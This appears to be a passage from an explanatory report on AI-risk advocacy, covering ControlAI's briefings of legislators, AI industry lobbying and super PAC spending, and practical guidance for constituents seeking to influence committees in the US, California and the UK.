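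Even committed supporters want different things. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, leads the campaign in Parliament. She told Ahmed that success would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails in place, but also "serious and significant investment" in British AI, which ControlAI does not campaign for. A minister could meet part of her request by giving AI companies more money.

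ControlAI has also spent most of its time on people who cannot introduce government bills. Its *Campaign Statement* says it has briefed the prime minister's office and presented a draft bill there, but lgonza's post reports only about one documented meeting with ministers on AI.

### Canada and the United States

ControlAI says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the UK, Canada, Germany and the United States, up from 279 in March 2026.

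The AI researcher Samuel Buteau leads the work in Canada. He briefed 34 lawmakers in February 2026, and ControlAI puts the total at more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months, over a quarter of the Canadian Parliament. The briefings helped bring about the ethics committee's hearings on superintelligence, where ControlAI's staff also testified. More than 30 Canadian lawmakers support the campaign. That is about one for every four briefed, compared with one for every two in Britain, perhaps because the Canadian campaign asks for a ban.

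Members of Congress are harder to reach. Over about nine months, ControlAI used the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff to meet 18 members, and aides from more than 90 offices. By its latest count, it has given more than 100 briefings to members and staff and helped people send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. It does not report how many supporters it has in Congress.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). Their bill would also pause the development of advanced AI. ControlAI was meeting congressional offices at the time, but that alone does not show that its briefings influenced the bill, and no public evidence links the two.

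### Other groups with other messages

Many organisations brief legislators on AI risk without asking for a ban. LaCasse reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a joint letter asking the Trump administration to publish how it reviews frontier models. A committee could use that information in its own oversight.

Some groups mainly explain the basics. García Martínez quotes an American advocate who writes as Mass_Driver. In December 2024, the advocate met at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Some of these offices belonged to members of the Judiciary Committee. The next spring, the director of a member's district office asked for help explaining what a data centre was. Offices that need this kind of help may find a briefing useful whatever the group's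 views on extinction.

Others try to show legislators that they have broad support. The Center for AI Safety, whose campaign arm co-sponsored SB 1047, said it would deliver signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in autumn 2026. The signatures are collected through Team Human's site, *#TeamHuman*, where popular video creators ask their followers to support international agreements to slow AI down. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has support from the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America, along with the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI. It is about keeping humans in charge of AI, which people can support for reasons largely unrelated to extinction, such as concern for their jobs or children.

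### Whether to lead with extinction

ControlAI's insistence on talking about extinction is controversial even among people who share its fears. When García Martínez first showed the statement to MPs and their aides, they told her nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". She kept it because leading scientists had used it and she did not want to change their message. She also warns against tailoring the message to each party, since lawmakers will notice the inconsistency and stop trusting whoever briefed them.

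The 125 signatures show that the aides were wrong, but not that the wording helped. ControlAI never tested a milder statement, which might have attracted fewer signatures or more. Some lawmakers may have declined to meet because the subject sounded absurd to them. Schiff and Schiff's experiment doesn't resolve this, because none of their emails was about extinction.

Another objection is that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. In March 2023 the AI researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made this argument against an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Critics of AI fellowships in Congress later made a similar argument. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim on about 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried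 about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation.

That study was of the public, who can worry about many things at once. A committee can hold only so many hearings, so a session on superintelligence can displace one on discrimination, though it doesn't have to. Parliament's human rights committee heard about extinction risk in 2025 and still wrote a report mostly about equality, privacy and compensation.

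If superintelligence could kill everyone, banning it makes sense, but legislators have to define it in a way that does not also cover useful products. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the Sanders bill fails to do this, because its sponsors say that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. A legislator who accepts the extinction argument might still vote against the bill for that reason.

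ControlAI replies that governments will bear the costs of preventing superintelligence only if they understand how dangerous it is. It therefore refuses to support policies that do not address the risk of extinction, such as a moratorium on data centres. Other groups prefer to start with easier issues. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute also wants superintelligence banned, advised Canadian MPs to start with child safety and add national security later.

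The disagreement is partly about whether a modest law would make a stronger one more or less likely. A law on testing and incident reports might give legislators the evidence and staff they need to go further, or it might let them feel that they had dealt with the problem. Although ControlAI seeks a ban, it also helped with NC12, which would not have stopped anyone from building superintelligence.

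## Industry lobbying and election spending on AI

Campaign groups that brief legislators about AI risk compete with companies that have far more lobbyists and money. The companies also disagree with one another. Anthropic has paid for campaigns in favour of AI regulation, while investors and executives linked to OpenAI have paid for campaigns against strict rules. Both sides lobby people in office and spend money on elections.

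### Federal lobbying

Organisations that lobby the US government must report their spending every quarter. The table's 2025 totals come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, Particle's *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* and Quartz (2026). Its figures for one quarter of 2026 come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Issue One campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

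| Company | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.1 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $9.4 million | about $3 million |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | just under $3 million | $1.2 million |

These six companies paid for 324 lobbyists in that quarter, about three for every five members of Congress. Issue One counted $41.8 million in lobbying spending by 11 companies and their main trade associations in the first half of 2026, 10% more than a year earlier. Anthropic spent more in those six months than in all of 2025.

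Spending rose again over the summer. According to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying between July and September, up 23% on the previous quarter. That implies they spent about $6.1 million in the previous quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. POGO evidently counts some payments that Issue One leaves out, so the two sets of figures cannot be combined.

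Nobody appears to have published a total for AI safety groups, but the amounts in individual reports are small. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported $230,000 for the third quarter of 2024. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied on catastrophic risk with a team of three, spent $74,165 in the second quarter of 2025, according to the tracking site Legis1, and a year later Meta was spending nearly that much every day. An affiliate of Coefficient Giving, a foundation that has funded AI fellows in Congress, filed two reports of $110,000 each for the second quarter of 2026. Neither report lists a subject, so the money may have been unrelated to AI.

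### What the disclosures leave out

Anthropic's (2026) lobbying report for January to March 2026 shows how little the public can learn from these forms. The company reported $1.56 million for all its lobbying, on subjects that included chip exports, children's online safety, healthcare, military contracts and AI standards, so a reader cannot tell how much was spent on AI risk. The form names the House, the Senate and the White House but no member or committee, so it doesn't show whether anyone from Anthropic met the House Science Committee. It lists several bills without giving the company's position on them. It gives more detail about the lobbyists' careers, including that one had been deputy chief of staff to a House member until that January.

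Total lobbying spending by companies such as Meta and Google overstates their lobbying on AI, because they also lobby on privacy, competition and other subjects. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts lobbyists' income from AI-related work at almost $130 million in 2025. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of all registered federal lobbyists, worked on AI that year. But that figure includes anyone who reported the subject even once, along with people who lobbied only on data centres or driverless cars.

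The federal figures also leave out state lobbying and the money companies give to think tanks and academic centres, as Tech Oversight's *Lobbying Tracker* notes. The missing state figures matter for AI risk because the only binding American laws on frontier models come from states.

### Ministers' meetings in Britain

The UK does not publish comparable spending figures, but ministers disclose whom they meet. A forum post by lgonza and a co-author counts at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI from October 2024 to December 2025. Of these, 314 were at the science department, about five a week. Industry outnumbered all others there by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings at the department, compared with 28 for everyone outside industry.

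The authors' group works closely with ControlAI, so they have an interest in showing that ControlAI faces powerful opponents. However, their count is based on public records, so anyone can check it.

The post sets these meetings beside ControlAI's 160 or more meetings with politicians, but acknowledges that the two are not comparable. A minister can draft a bill or drop one, while a backbencher can mostly ask questions and propose amendments. MPs who are not ministers also don't have to disclose their meetings, so it isn't publicly known how often Google's staff met the same backbenchers as ControlAI. And ministers meet AI companies for many reasons besides regulation, such as attracting investment or buying software. The ratio shows whom ministers listened to about AI in general, which may differ from whom they listened to about AI risk.

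### The companies' case for lobbying

Companies argue that they understand their products better than legislators do, and that rules written without their input may be impossible to follow. California's SB 1047 supports their argument, since a committee deleted one unworkable clause after the state's Chamber of Commerce objected to it. Companies also have a lot at stake. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills before the current Congress.

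This is a good reason for a committee to hear from companies, but a weaker reason for companies to spend on elections. The industry has a different argument for that spending. Supporters of the political group Leading the Future fear that strict rules would slow American companies down while China catches up. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for the group, told Axios that it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions".

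Anthropic lobbies for regulation of its own industry, and critics suspect its motives. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) quotes James Lewis, a former US diplomat, as saying that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". We cannot determine Anthropic's motive from its lobbying alone, because a company might ask for the same law whether it feared its own technology or wanted to burden its rivals. But SB 53, which Anthropic supported, puts most of its duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. Those duties apply to Anthropic but not to start-ups, so the law would be a poor way to keep new competitors out.

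### Super PACs on both sides

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it supports. It has to name its donors, but some of those donors are non-profits that can keep their own donors secret. By late September 2026, AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and such non-profits, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

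Most of the money went through two networks:

| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light regulation and fast development | Safety rules and transparency |
| Known donors | OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic, $40 million |
| Related super PACs | Think Big, American Mission | Public First, Jobs and Democracy, Defending Our Values |
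| Spending by late June 2026, with allied groups | $22 million | nearly $28 million |

The spending figures come from the newsletter Transformer, cited in Fortune (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). In October the head of one AI safety group told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". This is nearly true of lobbying but was wrong about elections, where supporters of regulation had spent more by June.

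White House adviser David Sacks backs a third group, Innovation Council Action. It planned to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Such a scorecard could pressure a committee member even if the group spent nothing in her district.

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost in November, including the South Carolina candidate who was their biggest general election bet. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election, and had spent $74.7 million on that side. Most of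 that money probably came from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent $58.6 million on three losing candidates.

Super PACs can make their record look better by supporting candidates who are certain to win. The largest crypto group, Fairshake, claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

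Republicans did badly in general, so the losses don't prove that the AI money was wasted, and some of these candidates might have lost by more without it. But the money also gave opponents something to attack. In North Carolina's first district, Democrats ran an advertisement against the Republican Laurie Buckhout over her support from an AI super PAC. The race was one of 136 in which Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements about holding technology companies to account. Tech Oversight, which supports such campaigns, wrote just before the election that Democrats had "potentially found a winning message", but a count of advertisements cannot show whether they won any votes.

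### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI, ran in 2026 for the Manhattan seat in Congress that Jerry Nadler was giving up. Leading the Future made him its main target, and its affiliate Think Big spent about $8 million against him in the Democratic primary, according to City & State (2026). Newsday (2026) reported that Bores warned the spending would deter other legislators.

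Groups with ties to Anthropic spent money in his defence. Earle puts the total at $10 million, while AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* puts it at $19.3 million, perhaps because it includes more groups. By either count, more AI money was spent supporting Bores than opposing him. He lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another state Assembly member, by 39% to 35%.

Leading the Future could claim a victory, but Lasher had other advantages. Nadler had picked him as his successor, and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him (NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*). Lasher won by four points, so any of these things might have decided the race. He had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so the industry's money helped replace one supporter of the law with another. Axios also doubted that the result would scare future candidates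 away from AI safety (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026).

Deterrence is still the effect that would matter most, but one election is not enough to detect it. A state legislator who drops a bill on frontier AI because she remembers the $8 million will probably not say why. Researchers could look for a fall in the number of such bills, but they would have to separate the effect of the spending from other causes, such as the threat of federal preemption. Two weeks after Bores lost, the governor of Illinois signed a stricter law than New York's, which is one early sign against deterrence.

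### Whether the money went to committee members

In the clearest case, super PACs that favor AI regulation spent money early in 2026 to support Valerie Foushee, Axios reported in April. Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, sits on the House Science Committee and helps lead her party's AI commission.

No published account appears to name a member of the House Science, House Energy and Commerce or Senate Commerce committees whom an AI super PAC tried to defeat. But nobody seems to have compared the committees' membership with the full list of candidates the two largest AI groups have supported or opposed. That list had 40 candidates for Congress by the end of June, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). The crypto industry showed a clearer interest in committees. It spent almost $13.5 million to protect Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska,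 and White attributes its interest in him to his seat on the Banking Committee.

### Money and meetings

The best evidence that campaign donations improve access to Congress comes from a field experiment unrelated to AI, which Joshua Kalla and David Broockman described in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). In 2013 a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members who lived in the district. All the people who hoped to attend were campaign donors, but the group told only a random third of the offices this. It told the other offices only that they were local constituents.

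| Most senior person offered | "Constituents" (127 offices) | "Donors" (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official, including legislative directors | 5.5% | 18.8% |

Donors were more than three times as likely to get access to a senior official and about five times as likely to get access to the member or chief of staff. The groups were small, and only 11 offices offered the member or chief of staff, 3 in one group and 8 in the other. The true gap in that second comparison could be anywhere from about 2 to 19 percentage points. Even among offices that knew they were dealing with donors, seven in eight did not offer the member or chief of staff.

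The experiment also involved only individual donors. A company like Google may get meetings because it employs people in the district or because staff need its technical knowledge, whether or not its executives give money. The experiment cannot show how much extra access a $10 million super PAC would buy.

### From meetings to votes

Kalla and Broockman did not test whether the meetings changed anyone's vote. The studies of lobbyists' briefings found little or no effect on legislators' public positions, though they left out the party leaders and committee chairs whom companies most want to reach.

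Comparing donations with voting records doesn't settle whether donations change how legislators vote, because donors choose candidates who already agree with them. Leading the Future supported Buckhout and two other Republicans, who all won their primaries in March. All three had written on their websites that China must not overtake the United States in AI, according to Good Morning America (2026). If any of them later voted against safety rules, the money might have helped that person win a seat in Congress without changing their views.

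Influence is easier to trace in a bill's text than in a vote. California's SB 53 was narrowed late in the process to satisfy its opponents, mainly the industry, which is good evidence that companies changed the law. It is not clear from these changes whether the companies succeeded through spending, good arguments or the fear of another veto by the governor.

Companies may also have the influence to keep committees from doing some things. Issue One alleges that the White House intervened so that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Alphabet would not have to testify at a Senate hearing on child safety planned for July 2026. Researchers who study only votes would miss a cancelled appearance.

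Companies do not always get what they want. The 2024 bill on the AI Safety Institute failed despite industry support. In 2025, the Senate removed a moratorium on state AI laws, even though many companies wanted the moratorium.

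## How a constituent can take part in a committee's work

A constituent with no lobbying budget can suggest a question for a hearing, send a committee evidence or ask for a change to a bill. The procedures are the same whether they want AI development stopped or want fewer rules. A request to change a bill has to reach the committee before the markup ends, because the committee can't change the wording after that.

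### Finding the right legislator

In the United States, people can find their representative by entering a postal code on the House's website, and each committee lists its members on its site. House Science has about 40 of the 435 representatives, so only about one district in eleven has a member there. Every state has two senators, either of whom might sit on Senate Commerce.

Committee membership will change when party leaders fill the seats, around the time the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Subcommittee seats are usually filled last. The Future of Life Institute's May 2026 guide is still useful for finding which committee covers a subject, but the Republican chairs it names will lose their posts.

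A constituent whose representative is not on the relevant committee should still start with that representative's office, because any representative can cosponsor a bill, pass a letter to a colleague on the committee or press party leaders for a vote. The constituent can also write to the committee's staff. Hearing notices often name someone to contact. For example, the notice for the Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2025) gives the clerk's email address and phone number. For the House Science Committee, it makes sense to write to both parties' staff.

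Writing to other districts' representatives is usually a waste of time. Many offices' web forms reject addresses from outside the district. "Constituents from our district take top priority over any other type of request," one House scheduler said, according to Roll Call's *Report Outlines Constituent Meeting Do’s and Don’ts* (2014).

The person to contact for a meeting is the scheduler, who manages the member's diary, according to GIH's *2025 Overview of Current Government Congressional Outreach* (2025), a guide from a network of health funders. A video call may be enough. In a pandemic-era survey by the Congressional Management Foundation (2020), a non-profit that advises congressional offices, 77% of respondents expected their offices to put more time and resources into remote contact with individual constituents.

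### Matching the request to the stage in the US House

| Request | Who can grant it | When to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a hearing | The committee's chair | Early in the year, while staff are planning the schedule |
| Question a witness | Any member of the committee | A few days before the hearing, or just after it |
| Add a document to the hearing record | Any member of the committee, if nobody objects | Before the hearing, or while the record is open |
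| Amend a bill | Any member of the committee | One or two weeks before the markup |
| Cosponsor a bill | Any representative | From the bill's introduction until the last committee reports it |
| Hold a floor vote | The majority's leaders | After the committee has approved the bill |

A question for a hearing has to be short enough for a member to read aloud and leave time for an answer. "How many safety incidents did your company report to CAISI this year?" is better than a paragraph about corporate secrecy, because it is obvious when a witness avoids it. If the member runs out of time, she can still send the question in writing within ten days of the hearing.

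Some House committees, such as Ways and Means, which writes tax law, invite written statements from the public. On House Science, an outsider normally needs a member to ask for a document to go into the record, so the constituent should send the aide a finished document with a date and a name on it.

Amendments take more preparation because the House's lawyers need time to turn a member's idea into legal text. A constituent who waits for the final text of the bill, which the committee may publish only 48 hours before the markup, will probably be too late to propose an amendment. She can work instead from the bill as introduced, or from a discussion draft if there is one. Markups are also infrequent. The House Science Committee lists six between late July 2023 and mid-July 2024, with a gap of nearly four months between two of them.

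Members of the minority party can also get amendments accepted. The House Science Committee's record of its AI markup on 25 June 2026 lists 20 amendments besides technical rewrites of the bills. The committee accepted 11 by voice vote, nine of them from Democrats, who were then in the minority. Members withdrew seven, and two failed in recorded votes.

The committee accepted three amendments to the CAISI bill, all of which gave the centre more to do. Bill Foster's dealt with standards for AI agents, Valerie Foushee's with research on how models reach their results, and George Whitesides's with AI that carries out AI research by itself. The two amendments that would have given the centre more money and more technical staff were among those withdrawn. A constituent therefore seems to have a better chance of getting a new subject added to CAISI's work than of getting Congress to fund it.

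A constituent can most easily ask her representative to cosponsor a bill. An aide can read a short bill in an afternoon, and a representative can cosponsor it without sitting on the committee. The current bills are about to lapse, so a constituent might ask her representative to be an original cosponsor, who signs on the day a bill is reintroduced. A floor vote is the hardest thing to ask for, but an ordinary member can still write to the majority's leaders to request one, as ten members did in September 2026.

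### Position letters in California

California makes it easier than Congress does for the public to put a view on record. Anyone can look up a bill on the legislature's website, see which committee will hear it and send that committee a position letter through an online portal. A one-page letter is usually enough, and it should give the bill's number and state a position in the first line, such as "support", "oppose" or "oppose unless amended".

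Each committee sets its own deadline for letters, often about a week before the hearing. A late letter will probably be left out of the staff's written analysis, which members read before they vote. The analysis lists supporters and opponents, though some committees name only organisations and give a total for individuals.

Anyone who proposes new wording should also send it to the bill's author and to the consultant, the committee employee who writes the analysis, because the two often settle amendments before the hearing. A letter that points out a specific flaw, like the loophole for copied models that staff found in SB 1047, gives them something to fix.

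At the hearing, each side usually has two main witnesses, who speak for a few minutes each. The chair then invites other people to the microphone to give their name, any organisation they represent and their position. They get no time to explain their position, so their reasons belong in the letter.

The Appropriations Committee sets aside bills that would cost the state a significant amount, then decides on hundreds of them at a single hearing, without testimony. SB 1047 lost some of its strongest provisions at this stage. A constituent who cares about a provision needs to write to the bill's author and the committee's members in the weeks before that hearing.

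### Written evidence in the UK

The web page of a select committee inquiry gives the questions, the deadline and a form for uploading written evidence. Under Parliament's guidance, contributors should:

- answer the inquiry's questions and not write about AI in general;
- explain who they are and why they are writing;
- begin with a short summary and number the paragraphs;
- keep to the word limit, commonly 3,000 words;
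- send new material, not something they have already published.

The committee decides whether to accept and publish a submission. Once the committee has accepted it, the contributor should not publish it elsewhere without permission until the committee has published it. Contributors can ask the committee to withhold their name or keep the whole submission confidential, but they need to ask when they send it. Committees do not take up individual complaints, and they avoid cases that are before the courts.

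A submission can be much shorter than the limit. An engineer who has seen a company hide an accident could describe it in two pages and recommend a reporting rule for the committee to adopt in its report. Once a committee has accepted evidence, parliamentary privilege protects it from being used in a libel case. Someone who has signed a confidentiality agreement should still talk to the committee's staff before sending anything.

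If no suitable inquiry is open, a person can write to a committee's chair to suggest one. On AI, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is now the more obvious choice. A person can also ask their own MP to put a written question to the minister. By convention MPs deal only with their own constituents, but anyone may write to a peer because peers have no constituents.

A person who wants a clause of a bill changed should write to the public bill committee instead. It accepts written evidence too, usually from the Commons' first debate on the bill until the committee finishes. Early evidence is more useful, because MPs may reach the relevant clause within days.

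### What congressional aides say persuades them

Neblo (2025), a political scientist who testified to a House subcommittee, estimates that about one in seven US adults contact their member of Congress in a year. In a district with 600,000 adults, that would be more than 1,600 people a week. Aides have to decide quickly which messages deserve attention.

*Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper, 2017) reports what roughly 190 aides told the Congressional Management Foundation in 2015 about how much influence different approaches might have on an undecided member.

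| Approach | Aides who answered "some" or "a lot" |
|---|---|
| Visit from constituents | 94% |
| Contact from someone who represents constituents | 94% |
| Individual email | 92% |
| Individual letter | 88% |
| Phone call | 84% |
| Visit from a lobbyist | 83% |
| Form email | 56% |

These are opinions, and aides have a reason to say that their bosses listen to voters. The foundation promotes contact with Congress, and one of the report's two sponsors, Broadnet, sells telephone town halls. The question also made high scores easy to reach, since even "some" influence counted. Nine of the ten approaches in the survey scored between 83% and 94%, so only the low score for form emails stands out. 47% of the aides believed that organisers sent most form emails without the constituent's knowledge or approval.

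The 2015 figures appear to be the foundation's latest on this question. Its president, Bradford Fitch, wrote in the Star Tribune's *'Special interests' in Washington are closer to home than you might think* (2023) that the same two approaches had consistently tied for first over 20 years, but he gave no newer percentages. The Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress 2024* (2024) surveyed 138 senior aides, about 5% of those invited, about how well Congress works, not what persuades its members.

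By contrast, LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress* concludes that constituents' messages do not reach members in any useful form and rarely influence policy. It attributes this to slow databases that let staff record little beyond whether a writer is for or against something. The results may depend on which staff were surveyed. Samantha McDonald questioned legislative correspondents, the junior aides who process the mail, according to the Congressional Management Foundation's *More Research Demonstrates the Ineffectiveness of Mass Email Campaigns to Congress*. The 2015 survey went mainly to senior staff, who see fewer of the messages that have no effect.

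Aides' complaints about what letters leave out may be more useful than their ranking. The Congressional Management Foundation's summary of *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017) reports that 91% of aides wanted to know how a bill would affect the district, but only 9% often received this. Similarly, 79% wanted a personal story and 18% often received one. Fitch and colleagues sum up the advice as four questions a message should answer: what the member should do, why, what the local effect would be, and how the writer is personally involved.

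The foundation also recommends getting to know the legislative assistant who covers the subject, as 79% of aides suggested. For AI, this is usually the one who handles technology or science. This assistant is easier to meet than the member and writes the recommendation on how to vote.

### A letter about CAISI's budget

Suppose that in mid-June 2026 a woman who runs the computer network at a small hospital lives in the district of a House Science member. The committee is about to mark up H.R. 9363, the bill to put CAISI into law, and she wants the centre to have more money. Her first draft is vague:

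> I am very worried about artificial intelligence, which is moving much too fast. Please do something to keep us safe before it is too late.

An aide can record this as concern about AI, but it doesn't ask for anything the member can do at the markup. A second draft does:

> I live in Millbrook and run the computer network at its hospital. The Science Committee will soon mark up H.R. 9363, which would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI. Please support an amendment to raise that to $100 million. Our suppliers keep adding AI to software that handles patients' records. My two colleagues and I have no way to test it, so we depend on someone else to do it properly. Could your technology aide tell me before the markup whether you will support the increase?

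The letter names a bill, an amount and a deadline, and the hospital gives the member a local reason to care. The letter's weakest point is the $100 million figure. If the aide asks why CAISI needs that much, the constituent would have to say that Obernolte had proposed that amount in his June draft.

A neighbour who thinks the government should stay out of AI testing could use the same form. He would ask the member to oppose any increase until CAISI had accounted for the $10 million it could receive in 2026, and might explain what federal testing rules would cost his software firm.

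Either letter would have had a limited effect that day because the amendment never came to a vote, though a member who had read the letter could have spoken for or against the amendment. The request was still worth repeating afterwards because Babin had left the amount open in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*. Roll Call reported that Obernolte expected to know the right figure once the bill was ready for the floor, so a second letter could have asked the member to send Babin and Obernolte a number before then.

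Winning the increase would not by itself have given CAISI any money. Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026) lists the House Appropriations Committee's markup of the relevant spending bill for 13 May, six weeks earlier. The proposal would have cut the budget of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, by $160 million, eight times what H.R. 9363 would authorise for CAISI. To influence the actual budget, the network manager also needed to write in early spring, when representatives send appropriators their funding requests. Many offices publish a form and a deadline for suggestions.

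### Advice from people who brief lawmakers

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) gives the most detailed practical advice on talking to legislators about AI risk. The advice is based on experience at ControlAI, not on tests comparing approaches. Much of it would also apply to a constituent with the opposite opinion on AI risk.

She recommends following up repeatedly, because a legislator who hasn't answered may have missed the message. She says nobody has been angry with her for it, and some have thanked her. But people who found the reminders irritating may have kept ignoring them. She never reproaches anyone for a slow reply. At the end of a meeting, she tries to ask whether a colleague might also be interested.

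Before a meeting in Britain, the constituent searches Hansard for what the parliamentarian has already said about AI. She assumes the parliamentarian has no technical knowledge and replaces terms such as "frontier systems" with plain explanations. MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom mainly handle constituents' problems, so the office rarely has anyone who can look things up later. A legislator also has to be able to repeat the argument to others, so one or two clear points are more useful than a thick file.

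Parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that her idea is stupid, so García Martínez judges a meeting by the actions they take, such as introducing her to a colleague. This is one reason to end a meeting by asking for a definite next step, such as "Will you ask the minister whether companies must report accidents?" A constituent can check the answer to that question more easily than a promise to keep the issue in mind.

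She gives every party the same message and says so when a question is outside her expertise. She also advises deciding beforehand which parts of a proposal are essential. For instance, the hospital's network manager might accept $50 million, but not a bill that gave CAISI new duties without new money.

The 2014 report covered by Roll Call also advises visitors to leave a one- or two-page summary and never mention campaign contributions. Linking a donation to an official act can look like attempted bribery, and congressional staff must keep campaign business separate from their official work.

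### When an advocate has to register

A person who writes to her own legislators without being paid does not have to register as a lobbyist in any of these places, but she may have to if she is paid for the work.

Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act, a paid advocate generally counts as a lobbyist if they make more than one lobbying contact for a client or employer and lobbying takes up at least 20% of their work for that client or employer over three months. An organisation with such an employee must register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. A group that only urges the public to write to Congress does not have to register.

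In California, someone who earns $2,000 or more in a month for lobbying state officials directly generally has to register, as does an employee who spends a third of their paid time on it. A group without a lobbyist must still file reports if it spends $5,000 or more in a quarter to influence state decisions, and the cost of a letter-writing campaign can count toward that total.

The UK's register is much narrower. It covers consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of paying clients. It leaves out companies' and charities' own staff, and anyone who speaks only to backbenchers or select committees. Both countries have separate rules for people who act on behalf of foreign governments.
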